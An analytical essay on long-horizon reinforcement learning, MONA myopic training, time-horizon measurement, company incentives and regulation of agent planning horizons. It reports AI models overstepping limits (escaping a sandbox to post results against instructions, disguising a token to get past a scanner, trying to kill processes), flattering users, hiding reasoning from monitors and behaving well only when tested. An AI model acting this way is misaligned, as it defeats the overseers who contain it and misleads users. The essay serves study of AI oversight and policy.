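Longer horizons make language-model agents more attractive to customers, who can hand over a whole job instead of supervising each part. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal general-purpose model that the company trained for long-running tasks and designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says persistence helps such models with difficult, open-ended problems, and that their work may take hours, days or even weeks.

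METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress on long tasks by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released August 2025). It later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026).

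A model with a 12-hour time horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the time-horizon figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, it was measuring an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Chen and colleagues, it is also disputed whether the trend extends from benchmarks to messier real work, and whether "the same" task means the same thing for models of different generations.

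METR's figures measure task length, which can grow without any change to the training horizon. Chen and colleagues report that the harness, the software that runs a model's tools, stores its notes and restarts it after an error, often limits task length. They also report that the same model can complete noticeably longer tasks in a better harness. An agent trained with MONA could also learn to finish a 40-step delivery job if its overseer's forecasts were good enough.

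Even so, training on long tasks probably lengthens the horizon in many cases, since an undiscounted reward for the finished result makes the horizon as long as the task. Rohin Shah said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in June 2026 that RL then covered periods of a week at most. He expected models trained this way to learn to grab short-term rewards rather than develop long-range ambitions that would make them seek power. But an agent can take thousands of actions in a week, and a reward for the result at the end can reinforce a preparatory act on the first day.

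OpenAI says its model was built for long tasks, but it doesn't say how far back its training carries a reward to earlier actions. Revenue figures don't show how much a longer training horizon is worth either, because customers pay for a whole product, including the underlying model, its tools and its harness.

### Costs of waiting for a result

Long tasks yield little training data for the computing they use. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the task took, and carries that much only when the model passes half the time. If the model passes one time in ten, each mark carries about 0.47 bits on average. A machine that runs one-minute tasks therefore collects at most 60 bits an hour, while one that runs ten-hour tasks collects at most 0.1. Running more copies in parallel produces more marks but uses proportionally more computing.

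The philosopher Toby Ord argued along these lines in 2025, concluding that RL on long tasks learns very little per hour of computing. This inefficiency puts some pressure on developers to keep tasks short or to score intermediate steps. Scoring intermediate steps doesn't shorten the horizon if training still adds up the scores. Spotify's daily updates similarly give the system earlier information about a reward that still covers 60 days.

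The argument also doesn't show that long-horizon training is a bad investment. One success on a valuable task may justify a great deal of computing, and a developer can train the model on short tasks first so that it doesn't fail nearly every long task.

### When short-term feedback harms users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too flattering. The company withdrew the update within days and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

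A shorter horizon can sometimes be less safe. A user may enjoy being told that a bad business plan is brilliant and rate that reply highly, then suffer when they act on it. Suppose the flattering reply gets a reward of 0.9 now, and the user's regret lowers the total by 0.5 next month. An honest reply gets 0.6 now and another 0.3 when the advice proves useful. With a one-step horizon, the model learns to flatter. If next month's result counts in full, the honest reply scores higher, with a total of 0.9 against 0.4.

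MONA wouldn't have solved this problem, because sycophancy is a single-step hack. The overseer would have to recognise the flattery and give it a low score, which is also the best remedy under ordinary RL if the overseer can do it.

But lengthening the horizon helps only if the later reward measures something users would endorse. If the model's later reward is how often people return to the app, and flattered users return more often, a longer horizon increases the reward for flattery. The recommender tests have the same problem. Returning to a podcast for two months is better evidence that someone likes it than one click, but it still measures only use.

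### A model that wouldn't give up

OpenAI's long-running model also showed a risk of agents that keep working towards a distant result. When earlier models met a restriction in their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them), they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways out of the sandbox.

In one internal evaluation, the model took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to submit them to a public page on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results there. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the technique and used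 it in their own entries.

In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions, and it tried to recover their solutions from the evaluation system. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

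This closely resembles the hypothetical ransomware agent, which learned to evade a scanner because training penalised it for setting off alarms. But OpenAI reports what its model did in use and doesn't say which part of the training made it so persistent. Rewarding finished tasks is a plausible cause, since a model that gets round an obstacle earns the reward and one that stops to ask may not. The incidents don't establish that it was the cause, because no comparable model trained with a shorter horizon faced the same obstacles.

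OpenAI paused internal access to the model. The company mainly concluded that checking actions one at a time isn't enough, because each can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It built a monitor that reads everything the agent has done so far and can pause the work and alert the user. It also turned the incidents into new tests and gave users a clearer view of what the agent was doing. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them following them for longer.

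OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was the model's attempt to kill every process it had permission to stop, which failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and said in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

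These results are encouraging, but they come from the developer. The replay was also an easier test than a new kind of failure would be, because the safeguards were built in response to the same kinds of failure.

OpenAI's experience also raises a problem for step-by-step approval. An overseer who judges each action separately may approve a whole harmful plan if every action in it looks harmless. A MONA overseer can read everything up to the current action, much as OpenAI's monitor does, which should help. But the monitor interrupts a plan the agent already has a reason to follow, while MONA is meant to prevent training from reinforcing such a plan.

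### Why MONA's designers advised waiting

OpenAI's response was close to what Farquhar and colleagues had recommended in early 2025, which was to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA. They reasoned that the agents of the time were weak, that people used them for low-stakes work, and that developers could probably notice and correct a reward hack before it did catastrophic harm. They published MONA early so that researchers could study its trade-off between safety and capability before anyone needed to use it.

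Google DeepMind's safety plan from the same year, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also discusses myopic training. But discussing the technique in a research plan does not commit the company to training commercial models with it, and the company's own researchers were advising against doing so yet.

However, a developer may need MONA sooner for a particular safety property if even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

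The researchers draw a rule from the loan experiment, in which a model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. If a reward works like a monitor, developers shouldn't train on it over the full horizon unless they can tolerate the model hiding its reasoning. The rule applies to current systems, including those for which the researchers don't recommend MONA as a general method. OpenAI's new monitor, for example, could become less reliable if the company used its alarms as a penalty in long-horizon training. OpenAI says it uses the monitor to interrupt the agent and alert the user, which doesn't create that problem.

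Farquhar and colleagues also say their general advice would change once developers can no longer assume that they will detect important reward hacks or be able to correct them. They expect MONA to become necessary at that point, though not sufficient. Warning signs include models that seem able to copy themselves, run in too many places to fix, or actively resist correction.

The 2026 incidents only partly meet this description. OpenAI's model escaped a sandbox and defeated a scanner, which is more than the agents of early 2025 could usually do, and OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed the behaviour. But the model didn't hide its intentions, and OpenAI could find the problem, pause access and make changes. The case for waiting depends on developers still being able to do all three as their agents take on longer work.

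## What would make a competing developer keep the horizon short?

The MONA paper advises developers to adopt its method only when they can no longer count on catching and correcting reward hacks. A company that shortened its horizon at that point would have to pay for the overseer's forecasts and give up some useful strategies. A rival that kept a long horizon could win its customers. Whether companies would use the method when they need it therefore depends on how much they would lose by it and on whether anyone can hold their rivals to the same limit.

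### A dial with a price

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes choices like the length of the horizon as dials that run from safer and less capable to more capable and less safe, and he thinks such dials are inevitable. For example, testing a model before release takes staff and computing that could go into the next model, and having people approve every plan slows the work down. The horizon is almost literally a dial, because the developer sets it as a number of steps.

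Byrnes expects some ambitious, competitive or desperate people to trade safety for capability unless something stops them. He therefore asks how large the "alignment tax" is, meaning how much capability, money or time a developer gives up by choosing the safer design. The tax is zero if the safe system is just as useful, and infinite if people can build only unsafe ones. He would discard a proposal only if the safe system could never carry out some of the unsafe system's plans, whatever its budget, and was also too weak to help with research on making advanced AI safe.

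An agent trained with MONA cannot learn some plans, however much training it gets, because no overseer would approve them in advance. It is unknown whether such an agent could still do useful safety research. It can learn more ordinary work with enough extra training, as with the delivery assistant that needed 400,000 scores instead of 10,000.

Koen Holtman, replying to Byrnes, objected to treating a lower tax as the main goal. He said that people who design laws and agreements want dials they can force selfish companies to use, so they need to be able to detect when a company has turned its dial the wrong way. He considered the cost to the company secondary. Byrnes agreed that it helps if outsiders can check a dial, but said that cost still matters because no enforcement is perfect. He argued that more people will pay a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%, even if both are compulsory. Holtman didn't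 think they fundamentally disagreed.

### Two companies in one market

A game with invented numbers shows how cost and detection jointly affect the choice of horizon. Two companies split a market worth 100 equally. If only one trains with a long horizon, its product is more capable and it takes 15 from its rival. Each company that trains with a long horizon also costs each of them 10 in expected losses from accidents, perhaps because an accident at one makes customers wary of both. The table shows what one company earns in this game and in two variations.

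| | Both short | Only this company long | Only its rival long | Both long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 50 | 55 | 25 | 30 |
| Gain of 8 instead of 15 | 50 | 48 | 32 | 30 |
| Liability of 10 | 50 | 45 | 25 | 20 |

In the original game, a company does better with a long horizon whatever its rival does. It earns 55 instead of 50 if the rival's horizon is short, and 30 instead of 25 if the rival's is long. Both therefore choose long horizons and earn 30 each, although they would earn 50 each if both chose short ones. Their extra capability wins them no customers overall, since each takes the same 15 from the other.

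A long horizon gains a company 15 and costs it 10, so a short horizon becomes the better choice once that gain falls below 10. Better or cheaper overseers could reduce the gain by making short-horizon products more competitive. Liability law could instead raise the cost. If a company with a long horizon has to pay another 10 to members of the public harmed by its accidents, the long horizon costs it 20 and gains it only 15.

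A ban enforced by fines changes the same calculation. Breaking it brings a net gain of 5, so the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to be more than 5. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, any fine above 10 is enough. If they catch one in twenty, the fine has to exceed 100, which is the value of the whole market. Reducing the gain from 15 to 11 would cut the net gain to 1, and the fine would then only have to exceed 20, so Byrnes is right that a lower tax makes enforcement easier.

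Even without a law, the companies might keep their horizons short if they compete every quarter and each threatens to lengthen its horizon permanently once the other does. A company that lengthens first gains 5 per quarter until its rival responds, then loses 20 per quarter. If it values each quarter's income at 90% of the previous quarter's, lengthening first leaves it worse off overall as long as the rival responds within 15 quarters. If a lone long-horizon company earned 30 per quarter instead of 15, the rival would have to respond within six. The rival would notice its income falling, but it couldn't tell from that alone whether the cause was a longer horizon or a better product.

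The model is heavily simplified. Its market has a fixed size, so customers gain nothing from more capable products, and its short-horizon systems never have accidents. The two companies are equally strong and agree on the risk. A more optimistic company that put its own accident costs at 2 would be much harder to persuade to keep the horizon short. The model also has no third company in a country without restrictions.

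Liability deters a company too little when the harm it could cause exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth 50 has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 5,000. The expected harm is 50, but the company can't pay more than it has, so liability adds only 0.5 to its expected costs. Similarly, Byrnes doesn't expect insurance to work for accidents that nobody knows how to price or that leave nobody alive to sue.

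### When companies don't weigh safety by its cost

The game also assumes that a company compares the true benefits and drawbacks of a safety measure. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) examines when this assumption is reasonable. It fits a developer that shares safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. It also fits a developer whose safety-minded employees can win concessions up to a certain burden on the company, for instance by threatening to quit, and can choose which concessions to ask for. In both cases, the developer is more likely to adopt a measure that gives more safety for the same burden.

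Other pressure comes from regulators, the public, or employees who haven't studied the problem closely. A company responding to them will choose the least expensive measures that satisfy them, which may do little for safety. Redwood Research says that a demand's chances then depend on how easy it is to understand and verify, who happens to like it, and its cost. A law limiting the yearly risk of an AI takeover would reward efficient measures, but Redwood considers such a law implausible because it expects companies to impose risks so high that a government that believed the risk estimates would take much more drastic action.

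A short horizon seems better suited to pressure from inside a company than to public pressure. Engineers who work on the training code can ask for it and see whether they got it, but the public is unlikely to campaign for a change in credit assignment. Redwood also recommends techniques that still work when a company isn't sincerely trying to make them work. MONA is weak by this standard because much of its safety depends on how carefully the developer keeps outcomes out of the approval score.

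### A ban on long-term planning agents

Governments could instead forbid the longer, more dangerous horizon. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes barring developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. The paper's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. Its lead author, Michael Cohen, also led the work on BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room.

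Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that tries to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to take control of that reward from people who might withhold it, if it gets the chance. They think tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, so they want the limit to apply before anyone builds one.

In a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen said he distrusts the tests because developers can't safely give a dangerous agent a real opportunity to escape, so they have to trick it with a false one. He said this could work for years, and across hundreds of papers, until an agent recognises the trick and behaves well to pass.

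The proposal defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and prefers the plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen called RL agents with long horizons the central example in current research. The definition sets no minimum length for the horizon, and it concerns the algorithm's design rather than how training assigns credit.

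Under that definition, a regulator could classify MONA either way. A MONA agent never learns from distant results, but its overseer approves of actions that serve a distant goal, and the agent may learn to make long plans to win that approval. BoMAI is easier to classify because it plans only for the current episode. Cohen admitted that BoMAI's isolation would be inconvenient for some uses, since it couldn't interact quickly with the economy. His interviewer, Jakub Kraus, expected businesses to build AI without such a constraint by default.

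To decide which agents are capable enough to ban, Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating the computing and training needed to produce them. Systems below some computing threshold would be exempt, as would systems that purely imitate people. In *Science*, Cohen and colleagues proposed enforcement based on mandatory reporting and controls on production. For other countries, Cohen suggested treaties with verification, or restricted access to the necessary hardware.

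The ban would catch some harmless systems. Cohen accepts this and even thinks some long-term planning agents would be "magnificent", but says nobody yet knows how to tell them apart from the dangerous ones. He hopes research will narrow the definition, though he doubts it can ever be very tight. Losing many useful agents is easier to justify if agents able to escape control are two years away than if they are thirty years away.

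A threshold based on training would also miss some of the risk. Osogami's *Position* (2025) argues that much of an agent's ability to plan can come from the computation it uses while running, which a limit on training doesn't count. It proposes regulating agents by their autonomy, measured by the sequences of actions they take without human involvement. This is easier to observe from outside than a training horizon, but it addresses a different problem, since an agent trained with MONA could still carry out a long sequence of actions. The measure would also miss a system that was trained with a long horizon but stops for permission at every step.

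Cohen complained that academics often dismiss his argument as speculation, or say that some other risk worries them more, without finding a fault in it. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't establish his premise about testing. OpenAI's problems with agents in 2026 partly support each side. The agents tried to get around their restrictions, but OpenAI found out, so developers can still learn a good deal by observing agents at that level. Cohen's claim is about more capable agents that know when someone is watching.

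The largest obstacle is commercial. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leading companies are increasingly focused on building agents that can plan and pursue goals across almost everything people do. The paper proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead, which explains the world without pursuing goals in it. The ban would stop companies from building the more capable versions of what they most want to sell, so it would need far more political support than a rule that imposed a modest cost on each company.

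### The European code of practice

European rules already mention long-horizon planning, but they don't restrict it. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Companies can choose to follow a code of practice to help show that they comply. That code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists 14 capabilities that may be sources of such risks, one of which is long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising.

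Under the code, a company identifies the risks from its model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess four risks, including loss of control. A company whose model plans well over long periods should therefore consider whether that ability makes loss of control more likely.

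The code's list covers what a model can do, not the horizon used in training. A model that learned to plan by predicting human writing has that capability even if every later update was myopic. Two other entries on the code's lists, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes, come closer to what safety researchers fear from long-horizon training. But a company has to look for these tendencies in the model, and an agent that hides them may pass.

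Some of the code's provisions could still lead a company to examine its horizon. A company has to reassess its safety framework when it has reason to believe that a material change in how it develops models will make the risks unacceptable. Moving from 40-step jobs to 400-step jobs could be such a change. Appropriate safeguards will also often have to match or exceed the state of the art under the code. If larger experiments showed that MONA is a practical way to prevent serious harm, a company might have to explain why it uses something else. The evidence so far comes from two-turn tasks and a small grid game, which is not enough to justify requiring that explanation.

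Companies also have some freedom in how they apply these rules to unreleased models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the EU rules and a similar Californian law, applies its risk process to externally deployed models. It covers internal models in some cases, where the risk comes from evading oversight. A developer chooses the training horizon long before either kind of deployment.

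### Could an inspector check a horizon?

Any rule about horizons needs an inspector who can tell whether a company has followed it. The inspector has to examine the training itself, not just test the finished model, because a system trained only on approval and one trained on distant results may behave the same way in a test.

| What to examine | What it shows | How a company could comply in name only |
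|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Which events produce a score | Wait for the final result, then enter it as an immediate reward |
| Credit assignment | Which scores train which action | Add a learned prediction of the final result and call it approval |
| Step and episode length | How much the agent does between scores | Treat a whole job as one step |
| Memory between episodes | What the agent carries from one job to the next | Keep only the notes from jobs that ended well |

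In principle, an inspector could check credit assignment directly on a saved training run by changing the reward at step 30 and recalculating the training signal for step 5. With a one-step horizon, the signal should stay the same. To check the overseer's approval scores, the inspector could replace everything after step 5 and have the overseer score step 5 again. If the new score differs by more than the overseer's scores usually vary, information from later in the run is affecting it.

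These checks would miss a company that counts many steps as one. If it calls a 40-step delivery job one action and scores it once, there are no later rewards to change, and the training is the same as ordinary RL. A rule that adopted Farquhar and colleagues' definition of a step would prevent this. But a single step can last a month, so the rule would also need to limit the time between scores, or what the agent can set in motion before the next one.

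The approval score is harder to check. An inspector can replace the ending of a run to test whether the overseer saw how that run turned out, but an overseer model may already have learned from the results of thousands of earlier runs. If misleading emails usually moved the delivery date in those runs, the overseer could give a misleading email a high score before the supplier replies, and still pass the test. The inspector would also need to see the overseer's training data, and someone would have to decide how much an overseer may learn from past results. A complete ban on such learning would be impossible to apply to human overseers, who forecast from experience.

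A company could also train several versions of a system on short-horizon rewards and release the one with the best long-term results. An inspector who looked at any single version would find nothing unusual. To detect this selection, the inspector would have to know about the other versions and how the company chose among them.

Training code is among a company's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would probably have to work under confidentiality rules. The EU code offers a partial precedent, since companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office unredacted copies of their safety frameworks. But a framework only describes a company's methods, and an inspector would need to run the code.

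### A simpler restriction that companies have adopted

OpenAI already recommends withholding one kind of information from training. Its September 2026 guidelines say that automated graders shouldn't see a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning many models write out before they act, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. People or other models can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if a grader marks it down, the model may learn to leave the incriminating parts out.

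The MONA paper warns against training on a monitor over the full horizon because of the same concern. Hiding the reasoning from the grader sacrifices much less than shortening the horizon, though, because the grader can still reward the final result. It is also easier to define, since an inspector only has to check which text the grader receives.

Even so, companies have broken the restriction by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of how graders saw its recent models' reasoning during part of their training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which gave evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar mistakes at Anthropic. It adds that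 Anthropic had less reason to prioritise protecting readable reasoning because its safety claims didn't rely much on it.

If careful companies can't reliably keep one piece of text away from a grader, they will probably also make mistakes in keeping the horizon short, which depends on several parts of the training system. Some of those mistakes would be hard to notice, because letting a later result into the approval score tends to raise the measured reward.

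A company can also follow the restriction and still lose what it was meant to protect, because hiding a model's reasoning text from graders doesn't help if the model stops writing it. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. According to The Next Web, the EU code requires companies to report to the AI Office on how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. A similar report on training horizons would at least let regulators compare companies.

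### What companies have volunteered

Companies do make large sacrifices for safety when they think the danger is close. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the company's work: an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

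So a cost of this size doesn't by itself rule out a short horizon. But OpenAI spent the money on monitoring and containing its agents and testing their behaviour, which let it keep the training method that makes them useful. These measures also followed a public incident, whereas MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody notices.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The company hopes these documents will eventually become "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. They would be a natural place for a company to state and defend its horizon. The guidelines reported so far concern other parts of training, but one may make the horizon more important. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI suggests adjusting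 graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. With a long horizon, such a penalty can teach a model to hide its exploits, as in the ransomware example. Keeping the model's reasoning away from graders reduces this danger, because a monitor may still find the plan in the reasoning, but the model can still be rewarded for hiding its actions.

Agreements between companies have so far included little about training methods. In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but if those controls don't cover the horizon, the company can pass with a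 horizon of any length.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. If these evaluators can run the training code and read saved runs, they could test a company's reward horizon by changing a late reward and seeing whether the training signal for an early action changes. If they can only test finished models, they will have to rely on what the company says about its horizon.
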